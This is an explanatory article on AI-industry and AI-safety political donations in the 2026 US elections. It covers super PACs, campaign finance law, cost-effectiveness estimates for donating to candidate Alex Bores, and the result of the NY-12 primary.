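# Political donations and super PACs as a means of influencing AI safety policy

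## Who is spending on American elections over AI, and what does the law allow?

People who want to change how governments regulate artificial intelligence donate to candidates, or to groups that campaign for and against candidates. In the United States, these donations grew large before the congressional elections of November 2026. Technology investors and executives donated to help elect candidates who favour light regulation and a single set of national rules. They were opposed by donors who worry about AI safety, meaning the danger that advanced AI systems will do great harm because someone misuses them or because they act in ways their makers neither intended nor can stop. Quite a few of these safety donors work at the companies that build the systems.

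Two networks did most of the spending. Leading the Future, which opened in August 2025, gets much of its money from OpenAI's president and from investors in the company. Public First followed some months later to counter it, and its backers include staff of OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) counted $50.7 million in spending by the two networks in the party primaries.

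Much of the fight is over preemption, which means overriding state AI laws with a federal one. By summer 2026, Congress had passed no general AI law, but several states had acted. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers of the most advanced AI to keep safety plans and report incidents. Its sponsor in the state legislature, Alex Bores, then ran for Congress in Manhattan, and his race became the main contest between the networks.

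### Three routes for a donor's money

American law tightly limits how much donors can give to a candidate but sets hardly any limits on how much they can spend talking about one.

Hard money goes directly to a candidate's campaign, which can spend it on any campaign purpose, such as staff, rallies or advertisements. An individual may give a candidate up to $3,500 per election, according to *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which enforces these rules. Primary and general elections count separately, so one person can give a candidate $7,000 across the two. The FEC's *Who can and can't contribute* says that corporations, labour unions, federal contractors and foreign nationals may not give to candidates. It is also illegal to give in another person's name, so a rich donor cannot hand ten friends $3,500 each to pass on. The FEC does not count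 permanent residents as foreign nationals, so an engineer with a green card may donate, but a colleague on a temporary visa may not. Campaigns report their donors, and the public record lists a donor's name and employer once their gifts add up to $200.

A super PAC is a committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, mostly through advertisements and canvassing, but may not give to a candidate's campaign or coordinate with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* traces these committees to two rulings of 2010. In *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court allowed corporations and unions to spend their own funds on messages that urge people to vote for or against a candidate. Two months later, in *SpeechNow*, a federal appeals court held that the government cannot limit gifts to a committee that only pays for such messages. Because a super PAC and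 a candidate may not share certain information about strategy or timing, many campaign strategists value a dollar given to a super PAC less than a dollar given directly to the campaign. Individuals, companies and unions may all give without limit, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not give at all, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC*. Super PACs report their donors to the FEC, but when a donor is an organisation, the report can leave out who funded that organisation.

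Such an organisation is often a 501(c)(4), a nonprofit named after a section of the tax code. The IRS, the US tax authority, lets these groups make lobbying their primary activity. They may also work to elect or defeat candidates, as long as that is not their primary activity. The law gives no exact figure, but *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, an article in Transformer, a publication on the politics of AI, explains that people usually read the rule as keeping election work below half of a group's spending. A 501(c)(4) may not donate to a candidate, Ballotpedia notes, but it may fund a super PAC, and it generally need not publish its donors. Election spending is called dark money when its original donors stay hidden, usually because the money has passed through a 501(c)(4).

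The line between advocacy and election work is also less clear than it sounds. Public First Action, the nonprofit in the safety network, ran an advertisement saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him about AI safeguards. Transformer points out that, because the ad did not tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under the tax rules.

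Another rule especially affects AI companies because they sell to the government. A federal contractor may not give to any federal candidate, party or committee, or to anyone else "for any political purpose or use", according to the FEC's *Federal government contractors*. The ban starts when an agency asks for proposals or opens negotiations, whichever comes first, and lasts until the work is done or the negotiations end. Corporations already cannot give to candidates, so the ban mainly stops incorporated AI companies from giving to super PACs. It does not cover state and local elections, and a contractor's employees may still give their own money.

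### The crypto model

The AI groups had a recent success to copy in Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry built for the 2024 elections. Fairshake raised $260 million, according to the blog Astral Codex Ten. In the same year, AIPAC, the pro-Israel group that had long been the most feared single-issue spender, raised $87 million, and a real estate group that usually comes next raised $20 million. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave Fairshake about $40 million or more, as did the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple. CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections* (2026) reports that Fairshake spent about $200 million of its money on the elections.

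Fairshake spent widely on likely winners in both parties, as industry groups have long done to get lawmakers to listen. It also picked a few critics and tried to end their careers. When Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman and critic of crypto, ran for the Senate in California in 2024, Fairshake spent $10 million on advertisements against her in the primary, where she came third. The advertisements attacked her where focus groups had found her weakest, chiefly over her alleged mistreatment of congressional staff. They did not mention crypto, which few voters cared about.

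Nobody can show that Porter would have won otherwise, as Astral Codex Ten acknowledges. But after Fairshake spent the $10 million, every other member of Congress could imagine being the next target, and repeating that threat costs nothing. The House passed a crypto-friendly bill that May with votes from both parties, and a law on stablecoins, digital coins pegged to an ordinary currency, came later. Candidates Fairshake supported won 85% of their primaries, but this is weaker evidence of its influence than it appears, because a group that gives to safe incumbents will have a high win rate whatever its money achieves.

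### Leading the Future

Andreessen and Horowitz used the same method for AI as they had for crypto. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook*, reported that Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with $100 million and aimed to defeat candidates who favour stricter regulation. Its donors include the two investors, their firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, the Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, the investor Ron Conway and the AI search company Perplexity. The political strategists Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto run the group.

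Leading the Future's totals need care because the group has announced more money than it has been paid. Astral Codex Ten put its starting fund at $200 million, well above anything the group itself later reported. The group said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025, but in April 2026 Transformer could find only $50 million of that in public filings. The same month, the network announced that its total had passed $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. The main committee's entire first-quarter income, $25 million, came from Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders.

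Brockman's case shows that the amount a donor gives can differ from the amount pledged. Early reports credited him with $50 million for Leading the Future. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, found $50 million from the couple in filings to June 2026, but they had split it between Leading the Future and MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported on October 1 that Brockman had told OpenAI's staff there were no plans to give Leading the Future another $25 million.

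The main committee passes much of its money to two partisan arms, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. Each received $5 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $10 million in the second, and a state-level committee in Florida got $3 million. Separate arms let the same donors tailor their messages to each party's voters. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns and found that Think Big praised a Utah Democrat for having "fought back against MAGA", while another advertisement promoted a Texas Republican as a "MAGA warrior". The network also has a 501(c)(4), Build American AI, for advocacy.

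Leading the Future says it wants better regulation rather than none. Vlasto told CNBC that the group wants a "broad, national, consistent framework" soon, while the technology is young and spreading fast. The argument has force because companies offer the same model in every state. If state laws differ, a company must either comply with each one or build to the strictest, and large firms can afford the lawyers more easily than small ones. Moffatt and Vlasto also say that light national rules will help the country compete with China and create jobs.

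Leading the Future even supports the RAISE Act in its final form. Before signing it, Hochul persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting duties and reduce the penalties, which brought the act closer to California's law. Leading the Future still spent millions against Bores, who had wanted the stronger version. Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, agrees that preemption would be natural if Congress adopted a comprehensive federal approach. The networks therefore disagree about how much Congress must enact before the states lose their power to act, and how demanding the federal rules should be.

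Other industry money is outside this network. Meta started its own super PAC for California at about the same time and promised tens of millions of dollars. Innovation Council Action, a 501(c)(4) backed by White House adviser David Sacks, planned to score members of Congress on their support for the president's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to support or oppose.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

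Two former members of Congress, Oklahoma Democrat Brad Carson and Utah Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action in late 2025. It is a 501(c)(4) with three affiliated super PACs. Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and Public First PAC works with both.

Its best-known donor is Anthropic. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift and listed the policies it hoped to advance, including transparency from the developers of the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and opposition to preemption unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards. The press took the gift for campaign money, and Bloomberg Law (2026) ran the headline "Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety."

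In April Anthropic told Transformer that it had barred Public First Action from using its first $20 million gift to influence federal elections. Neither organization had mentioned this restriction until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on contributions from government contractors. The question was fair because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had cited a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, awarded in July 2025, in a statement on the company's relations with the Trump administration. On July 21, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift, bringing the total to $40 million, and said that neither gift could be used to elect candidates for federal, state or local office. The contractor ban does not cover state and local races, so it does not fully explain these restrictions.

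Restricted money can pay for lobbying, polling, public education and issue advertisements, which Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group* (2026) describes as messages about a topic that stop short of asking for a vote. In July Public First Action announced a $15 million project of this general sort to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). The gifts may also help the group's election work indirectly, because if Anthropic covers the advocacy budget, Public First Action can reserve its other donors' money for elections. And if election work must stay below half of all spending, $40 million of advocacy allows nearly $40 million of campaigning, provided other donors supply it.

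Other donors did supply a good deal of money. When the restriction became public, the three super PACs had reported only $3.48 million in spending, and Transformer wondered whether the network was a "paper tiger". But in the second quarter Public First Action sent nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. If Anthropic's terms held, that money came from donors the public cannot identify. By the end of June the network had spent $20 million, compared with Leading the Future's $24 million. Public First Action said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, $20 million of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

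The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) reported that Amodei separately gave $1 million of his own money in May 2026 to Public First PAC, which can spend it for or against candidates. The contractor ban does not cover an employee's own money. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave the same super PAC more than $2 million.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
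|---|---|---|
| Launch | August 2025 | Late 2025 |
| Super PACs | Leading the Future; Think Big (Democrats); American Mission (Republicans) | Public First (both parties); Jobs and Democracy (Democrats); Defending Our Values (Republicans) |
| 501(c)(4) | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Main known donors | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders; the Brockmans | Anthropic ($40 million, none of it for elections); Dario Amodei ($1 million) |
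| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 30, 2026 |
| Spent by the end of June 2026 (CNBC) | Over $24 million | $20 million |
| Super PAC cash at the end of June 2026 (Axios) | $31.5 million in the main committee alone | About $2.1 million in all three |

The last row shows where the industry side kept its advantage, although these filings don't include Public First Action's own bank balance. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), citing the Intercept, reports that Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on general election races by October 26 and still held $34 million across its network.

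Published totals for the whole field differ because they count different things. *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026), by the Campaign Legal Center, which favours stricter campaign finance law, counts more than $180 million given by AI developers and a few leading individuals to super PACs and dark money groups, so its total includes Anthropic's restricted money. CNBC's total of more than $200 million is what the two networks say they have raised from all donors. Adding up every committee's receipts gives a still higher total but counts some money twice, because the $10 million that Leading the Future passed to Think Big appears as income for both.

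### Lab employees and earning to give

AI company employees also donate directly to candidates. Anthropic employees had made 302 donations worth more than $880,000 by the end of March 2026, according to Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. That is over $12,500 per donor, which implies only about 70 donors. The median donation was $3,500, the most a person may legally give one candidate per election. The three largest donors gave more than $146,000, $87,000 and $52,000 by donating to many campaigns. OpenAI employees made 162 donations worth more than $300,000. These figures rely on the employer each donor lists, so they contain some errors, such as a person still listed under OpenAI after leaving for Anthropic in 2024.

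Effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good, is part of the explanation. Some of its members practise "earning to give", which means taking well-paid work in order to donate much of the income. Many others joined AI companies because they thought the technology was important and dangerous, and ended up earning high hundreds of thousands of dollars a year or more. People in both groups can afford the maximum gift and care about the same issue.

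The hard money rules suit such a group unusually well. Even a billionaire can give a candidate no more than $7,000, and a supporter who can spare only $25 gives 1/280th of that. Astral Codex Ten, which asked its readers to donate to Bores on the day the campaign began, calculated that a thousand effective altruists giving $7,000 each would raise $7 million, about as much hard money as any cause can gather. The post argues that AIPAC owes much of its strength to a donor base of this kind.

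The giving so far has been much smaller and has gone mostly to two candidates. By the end of March, Anthropic employees had given $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Scott Wiener, the California state senator behind the state's AI safety law. By the end of June, according to Mission Local, 45 employees had given Bores $254,000 and 34 had given Wiener about $200,000.

Anthropic also set up a conventional corporate PAC, AnthroPAC, in April. This type of PAC takes voluntary donations of up to $5,000 a year from each employee and, unlike a super PAC, may donate to candidates. AnthroPAC had raised $119,019 by late May but had not yet chosen whom to support.

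Employees can also donate to super PACs. The Anthropic researcher Daniel Ziegler gave $790,000 to DREAM NYC, a super PAC that backed Bores, and an OpenAI employee gave it $200,000. Sixteen OpenAI employees gave a total of $86,000 directly to Bores, while OpenAI's president helped fund the campaign against him.

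## How much good does a donation to a safety-minded candidate do?

On October 20, 2025, the day Alex Bores announced his run for Congress, Eric Neyman published an estimate of how much good a donation to the campaign would do. Neyman was putting together a group to rank political donations by how much they improve the long-term future. He estimated how much a donation raises Bores's chance of winning, and then how much a win would reduce the danger from AI. Election statistics help with the first step, but Neyman had to rely on his own judgement of how governments will behave for the second.

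### What it costs to raise the chance of winning

Bores was running in New York's 12th Congressional District (NY-12), a part of Manhattan so Democratic that whoever wins the party's primary takes the seat. Extra votes in that primary change the outcome only if Bores would otherwise narrowly lose. The calculation therefore requires an estimate of how much it costs to gain each extra vote and the probability that the race is close enough for those votes to change the result.

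Neyman estimated that each additional net vote would cost $300 in extra spending, or $300,000 for 1,000 votes. He started from $100 for a primary that gets little press, a rule of thumb based on numbers that experts mention casually and his own sense of what campaigns spend, though he admitted he had no good source for it. He tripled that figure because a rich district would attract a well-funded race, where each extra dollar does less, and because advertising in New York is expensive.

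Neyman estimated a 1.6% chance that Bores would lose by fewer than 1,000 votes. He began with a crude model in which the winner's margin is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 30 percentage points, so it is under one point 1 time in 30. With three serious candidates, Bores is in the top two in two-thirds of those cases and finishes second in half of those, which gives a 1 in 90 chance that he loses by less than a point. A fuller model drew vote shares at random around Neyman's guesses: 35% for Micah Lasher, a state legislator with strong establishment ties, 25% for Bores, 15% for the city council member Erik Bottcher and 25% for everyone else. Bores lost by less than a point in 1.45% of the draws. About 90,000 people vote in the district's primaries, so 1,000 votes is slightly more than a point, which raises the estimate to 1.6%.

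Spending $300,000 therefore adds 1.6 percentage points to Bores's chance of winning, or one point for about $190,000.

That covers only advertising. Early fundraising also helps unions and politicians judge who can win, and they prefer to endorse likely winners. Political operatives told Neyman that early money is worth two to four times as much as late money. He took the low end because operatives have a reason to hurry donors, and valued money given in 2025 at twice the later rate. He valued launch-day money at 2.5 times the later rate because campaigns publicise their first-day totals. Dividing $190,000 by these factors gives about $75,000 per point on launch day and $95,000 for the rest of 2025.

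The last step accounts for the hostile spending that a donation provokes. If Bores raised an extra $1 million, Neyman thought there was an 80% chance that the industry's super PAC would attack him in any case and would spend perhaps $300,000 more than otherwise. He also saw a 5% chance that the extra money would draw the super PAC into a race it would have ignored, where it would spend about $2 million. He counted a super PAC's dollar as worth a quarter of an early dollar given to a campaign, so the expected damage is $60,000 plus $25,000, or 8.5% of the million. He rounded this up to 10%. After this adjustment, a percentage point costs about $85,000 on launch day and $105,000 later in the year.

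On these figures, a person who gave the full $7,000 on launch day had about 1 chance in 1,200 of changing who won. Half of that money was reserved for the general election, so the campaign could not spend it on the primary, but it still counted in the fundraising totals that endorsers look at. Donors would get that half back if Bores lost the primary, which Neyman thought 80% likely.

### What a win is worth

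Neyman measured the value of a win by how much it would reduce existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential. He thought this risk would be 5 percentage points lower if the US government made wise decisions about AI than if it made unwise ones. Congress, he guessed, accounts for 10% of what the government does on the matter, and having Bores there would make Congress 2% better. He doubled the result because perhaps half the benefit would come by other routes, such as a later cabinet post, to which he gave Bores a 4% chance if elected. The product is

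0.05 × 0.10 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000.

The 2% is the hardest of these numbers to check. Neyman reasoned that Bores might be the only member of Congress who had expertise in AI safety and wanted to put it first. Congress passes a budget of about $7 trillion each year, and one determined member can sometimes steer a tiny share of it, perhaps $1 billion. Bores could also add safety provisions to other members' AI bills, or sponsor a major bill if the political mood changed. But an expert interviewed in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) said that one fairly junior member was unlikely to have an enormous effect on any AI law passed in the next couple of years.

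At $85,000 per percentage point of win probability, a certain win would cost $8.5 million. Returns diminish, so nobody could buy a certain win at that price, but the figure is useful for comparing small donations. Assuming a win removes 0.02 percentage points of existential risk, the cost is $4.25 million per 0.01 points. A commenter on Michael Dickens's *Epistemic Spot Check* (2025), which re-ran Neyman's numbers, had seen $100 million per 0.01 points used as the upper limit for a good bet.

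Since every step is a multiplication, a factor that is ten times too high makes the whole answer ten times too high.

| Assumptions | Cost of one point of win probability | Cut in existential risk if Bores wins | Cost per 0.01 points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neyman's launch-day figures | $85,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $4.25 million |
| Bores makes Congress 0.2% better, not 2% | $85,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $42.5 million |
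| A vote costs $3,000, not $300 | $850,000 | 1 in 5,000 | $42.5 million |
| Both changes | $850,000 | 1 in 50,000 | $425 million |

Either error alone would leave the donation below the $100 million threshold, but both together would put it far above. Both errors are plausible. Neyman himself guessed that a vote costs $2,500 in a close general election, where most people have already chosen a party.

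### Would Lasher have done as much?

The 2% should measure the difference between Bores and whoever would win in his place. The likely alternative was Lasher, who won in June 2026. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

At a fundraiser described in Dollars & Sense's *The AI Safety War in My Back Yard*, Lasher called himself the one candidate who had "voted consistently for regulation of artificial intelligence". Bores had often been the only Democrat to vote against Lasher's AI bills, which would have limited how banks use AI in lending and how employers use it in hiring, among other things. Bores mostly objected that the bills were too broad. The economist who wrote the article had hosted the fundraiser, but conceded that Bores could have a legitimate concern.

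These bills deal with everyday uses of AI, and a donor who worries about catastrophe may not mind how Bores voted on them. The bigger difference for such a donor is how each man would spend his time. Axios' *Alex Bores, target of AI super PACs, rolls out AI plan* (2026) reported that Bores was making AI safety central to his campaign. In April 2026, the Micah Lasher campaign's *Platform and Policies* had twelve sections, from housing to foreign policy, and none on AI. NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* likewise described a campaign about Democratic politics, housing and affordability.

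So the two would probably have voted similarly on a federal version of the RAISE Act, and little of the 2% can come from voting. Most of it would have to come from drafting bills, persuading colleagues and bargaining over budgets, which few members do for an issue that isn't their priority. Neyman's case rested mainly on that work, but he never quantified what Lasher would have done. If Lasher would have provided half the benefit, the reduction in risk falls to 1 in 10,000.

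Donors who want a ban on frontier AI development have another reason to hesitate. A reader of the original estimate pointed to posts in which Bores praised AI innovation and a new state research lab. The reader feared that Bores would resist a ban more firmly than an average Democrat, who might accept one if public opinion shifted. On that view, electing Bores makes strict rules less likely, even though it improves the odds of moderate ones.

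### A replication and a revision

Dickens agreed with the structure of Neyman's model of the race but replaced most of its single guesses with ranges. His 50% interval for the cost of raising the candidate's chance of winning by one percentage point was $36,000 to $380,000. Neyman had given $40,000 to $170,000 for launch-day donations, which Dickens converted to $49,000 to $210,000 for donations in the rest of 2025, the period his own range covers. Dickens's range is wider mostly because he was uncertain about the cost per vote, for which the top of his 50% range was ten times the bottom. He thought another five to ten hours of research on that number would improve the estimate more than anything else.

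Dickens also suspected that the 10% allowance for hostile spending was too low, though he kept it. He worried less partly because he mistakenly believed that super PACs cannot directly advertise for or against particular candidates. By April 2026, the super PAC Leading the Future had spent about $2.5 million on advertisements attacking Bores. This makes it more likely that the allowance was too low, unless such attacks backfire, as Neyman came to believe these had.

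Neyman revised his figures that month in *Update on the Alex Bores campaign* (2026). He now expected a $3,500 donation to gain about five votes, down from 12 in his October model, and to raise Bores's chance of winning by a little over 0.01 percentage points, down from about 0.04 on launch day.

Much of the drop was predictable. The last quarterly fundraising report before the June primary covered money raised by March 31. The only remaining report was due 12 days before the vote, so a donation could now do little to impress endorsers. Without the bonus for early money, $3,500 has an effect of about 0.018 points in the October model. Neyman multiplied this by about 1.5 because the race had stayed close. He also divided it by about 2.5, partly because the campaign and outside groups were spending more than he had expected, which made each additional advertisement less effective. The other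 reason was that he had become slightly more doubtful about campaign spending in general. These adjustments leave 0.011 points, or a little over $300,000 per percentage point. Former mayor Michael Bloomberg alone put $10 million behind Lasher, according to Fortune (2026).

Neyman still recommended donating. He had raised his estimate of Bores's chance of winning from 20% to 30%, and he thought a win would now be more valuable. Friends in Washington had told him that advisers were telling members of Congress to avoid pro-safety positions for fear of Leading the Future, and he expected a Bores victory to reduce that fear.

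### Does campaign money move votes?

Academic research weakly supports a cost per vote in the low hundreds of dollars. In a quick search, Dickens found Bombardini and Trebbi's *Votes or Money?* (2007), which estimated the cost at $145 using elections from 1990 to 2000. Inflation alone would bring that to well over $200 today, but the study covered general elections, where votes probably cost more than in primaries. Gerber's *Does Campaign Spending Work?* (2004) used experiments that sent campaign mail to randomly chosen households, and found one extra vote for every 12 households. At a few dollars per household, that is well under $100 per vote, which Dickens considered implausibly low.

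Adam Bonica's 2017 study of fundraising is relevant to the value Neyman gave to early money. It found that early fundraising strongly predicts who wins contested primaries, partly because candidates who fall behind drop out and partly because money attracts support from party organisations. But donors also prefer likely winners, so some of the pattern would appear even if money had no effect on the results. The pattern also has exceptions, such as Carrick Flynn, who had about 90% of the money in his 2022 Oregon race but got half as many votes as the winner.

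Tom Smith, who volunteered for Bores, found in *Gears for political races* (2026) that about 2% of open-seat primaries are decided by 100 votes or fewer, excluding three states with unusual rules. Many primaries have far fewer voters than NY-12, so the rate doesn't apply directly to that race, but it makes Neyman's 1.6% chance of losing by fewer than 1,000 votes look reasonable. Smith also estimated that $3,500 gained about 25 votes on launch day and about four near the end, close to Neyman's figures. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both men favoured Bores and were judging the same race.

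Smith doubted that the campaign had run out of useful things to buy. For example, it would not pay for closer parking for one of its best volunteers, who drove the candidate's car to resupply canvassers, then parked it 45 minutes from home and took the subway back every day. Smith admitted in the post that he had not looked deeply into the research on whether advertisements work, and he added two studies when a reader asked for evidence.

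Smith's most striking evidence comes from Iowa, where Josh Turek beat Zach Wahls in the 2026 Democratic primary for the Senate. By Smith's account, Wahls led by about 15 points before a super PAC spent about $10 million supporting Turek, who then took a 20-point lead and won by about 25 points. Smith calculated that the money shifted the margin by about 75,000 votes, at a cost of roughly $130 per net vote, and suggested raising that figure to $200 to allow for other causes of the shift.

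The timing of Turek's rise is consistent with VoteVets's spending having helped him. FM3 Research's *Iowa U.S. Senate Democratic Primary Election Survey Results* (2026), which VoteVets paid for, put Wahls ahead by 34% to 25% in mid-March and Turek ahead by 48% to 28% in late April. In those weeks the share of voters with a good opinion of Turek rose from 37% to 58%, while opinion of Wahls hardly improved. Each candidate's own campaign spent only $1.5 million on advertising, according to NOTUS's *Josh Turek’s Big Win Places Him at the Heart of Democrats’ Hopes*.

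However, 41% of voters in the March poll had not chosen either man, and they had reasons besides advertising to choose Turek. The party's Senate leaders preferred him, and The Gazette's *Campaign Almanac* (2026) reported as early as February that national Democrats were quietly taking sides. Both candidates campaigned on their ability to beat the Republican in November, and Turek, a Paralympic gold medallist, had an appealing story. *Turek Continues to Hold Commanding Lead Over Wahls in Iowa* (Jensen, 2026) credited his "message and profile".

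Smith's price is therefore probably too low. Starting from the nine-point lead that FM3 found raises it to about $160 per vote, or about $310 if advertising caused only half of the swing. Both figures are averages over $10 million, and the last dollars presumably bought fewer votes than the first. Iowa shows that heavy advertising can transform a primary between candidates whom many voters don't yet know, but it is much weaker evidence of the price of one more vote in Manhattan, where advertising costs more and voters had already seen a great deal of it.

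### Compared with other uses of the money

In December 2025, Neyman estimated that a donation to Bores that month did about 25 times as much good as one to a standard AI safety charity such as the Long-Term Future Fund. For donors who care only about preventing AI from taking control away from people, his estimate was about 10 times.

The gap between the two comes from Neyman's view of the future. He gives a 75% chance that AI does not take over and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance that the future goes extremely well. Making a takeover one percentage point less likely therefore adds only 0.2 points to the chance of an excellent future, while raising the chance that things go extremely well without a takeover by one point adds 0.75. Neyman rated Bores highly on the second count because he thought Bores was unusually competent and honest.

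Both multiples depend on the date of the gift and on every guess in the model. By April, a dollar did about a third as much for Bores's chances as it had in December. That alone would cut the multiples from 25 to about 8 and from 10 to about 3. If one of the other inputs is also ten times too high, the charities do more good per dollar.

In October, Neyman guessed that spending $500,000 to $1 million on training could create one additional career in AI governance, so the $8.5 million that notionally buys a Bores win could create about ten. He considered Bores in Congress substantially more valuable than ten such careers, though perhaps less than ten times as valuable. He thought technical research needed small donors least, because billionaires already fund the best of it. He rated a launch-day donation to Scott Wiener in California about 75% as good as one to Bores.

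Super PACs also compare poorly with early gifts to a campaign. Neyman's factor of four means that $1 million to a super PAC does as much as $250,000 in early hard money, which 36 people could supply by giving $7,000 each. But half or more of that advantage comes from impressing endorsers, and that part disappears late in the race, when a dollar to the campaign would be worth at most two super PAC dollars. Anyone who wants to give more than the legal maximum has to accept the super PAC's lower value or give to another candidate.

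A different argument for political giving also relies on the legal maximum. In *Coming Around To Political Donations* (June 2026), Jeff Kaufman explained why he thought he should make politics his main form of giving. Most charitable money cannot legally go to candidates, including much of the money expected from Anthropic employees, who have put it in donor-advised funds, which can pay out only to charities. Very rich donors can give a candidate no more than Kaufman can. His money is therefore unusually well suited to filling a gap that larger donors cannot fill, whereas a charity that loses his donation can look for another funder.

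This reasoning depends on there being candidates worth electing and a way to recognise them, but not on the multiple of 25. Kaufman had usually given through funds whose staff compare charities for donors, but campaign finance law rules out that arrangement for candidates. He relied instead on recommendations from Neyman's group, the Secure AI Project and others who follow politics, and he spoke briefly with Bores himself. After donating to Flynn in 2022, he also looked for candidates who had already won an election. He said he had mixed feelings about the change because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people, whom his money would clearly benefit.

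## What did the spending achieve in the 2026 elections?

Both AI networks spent more on Alex Bores than on anyone else in 2026, and he lost the Democratic primary in NY-12 on June 23 to Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. With 98% of ballot scanners reporting, Bores trailed by about four percentage points, according to City & State (2026), a magazine on New York politics.

About 90,000 people vote in the district's primaries, so the four-point gap was roughly 3,600 votes. Donors had hoped to tip a race that Bores would otherwise lose by fewer than 1,000. Neyman estimated in April that $3,500 gained about five votes. At that rate, closing the gap would have taken about $2.5 million more, or 720 such gifts, even without diminishing returns. One result can't show whether Neyman was right to put the chance of a very narrow loss at 1.6%. But Bores won about 35% of the vote, more than the 25%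 Neyman had guessed on launch day.

### The fight over Bores

Leading the Future had little to fear from one more junior member of Congress, but it could make an example of the RAISE Act's sponsor. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who founded a technology trade group, said Leading the Future's message was that politicians who push for AI regulation without the industry's input become targets. Public First's message was that it would support politicians who led such a push. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology money in elections, told Michigan Public before the vote that these super PACs were largely trying to influence other candidates.

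Published totals for the race differ because they cover different groups. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge counted $21.3 million from the two networks together, which implies about $13 million for Bores. Rogelberg's figure of $19 million covers all the super PACs on the safety side. The super PACs DREAM NYC and You Can Push Back also supported Bores. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen funds You Can Push Back, which works mainly on AI regulation.

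Bores's allies therefore outspent Leading the Future by about two to one, though Michael Bloomberg's $10 million for Lasher closed most of that gap. Pro-safety super PACs also put a much larger share of their spending into the race. By late June, they had spent nearly $28 million on all the 2026 elections, about two-thirds of it to support Bores. Groups on the industry side had spent $22 million, a little over a third of it against him.

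Some AI safety advocates think the attacks helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat. Calvin also noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result. But little-known candidates often rise in the polls as a campaign goes on, and Bores also had at least $13 million of spending in his favor. Some of that money might have been spent only because Leading the Future opposed him, so even a perfect measure of each advertisement's effect would not show whether the attacks helped him overall.

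It is also unclear whether the attacks caused Bores's defeat. Jerrold Nadler, who was retiring from the seat, endorsed Lasher in February, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Governor Hochul also supported Lasher. The two leading candidates had different home bases, with Lasher representing the West Side in the state legislature and Bores the East Side.

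A loss can frighten other politicians even if the attacks didn't cause it, as Katie Porter's did after Fairshake's campaign in California. But Bores's loss in Manhattan is a poor warning against voting for AI regulation, because the winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and promised to pursue much the same AI rules. On election night he told the two big AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." A politician who studied the race might still conclude that it is dangerous to be the industry's main target.

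In Utah, Republican Doug Fiefia had more direct reason to be afraid, because the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill when he was a state representative. He attacked AI super PAC money during his campaign for the state Senate, won on the same day Bores lost, and said he would keep working on AI policy.

Kovacevich thought neither side had gained much in Manhattan. Leading the Future had not kept a supporter of regulation out of the seat, and Public First could not claim to have elected a champion. This seems right about the seat itself, but the publicity may have mattered more. Bores later said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. Yet when Blue Rose Research asked more than 6,000 people about 39 issues, AI ranked only 29th, though its importance to voters had risen more than any other issue's.

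### Other primaries and the trouble with win rates

By late June, NY-12 was the only race in which one side had supported a candidate the other opposed. Elsewhere, both sides usually backed candidates who had other advantages, and their advertisements often did not mention AI.

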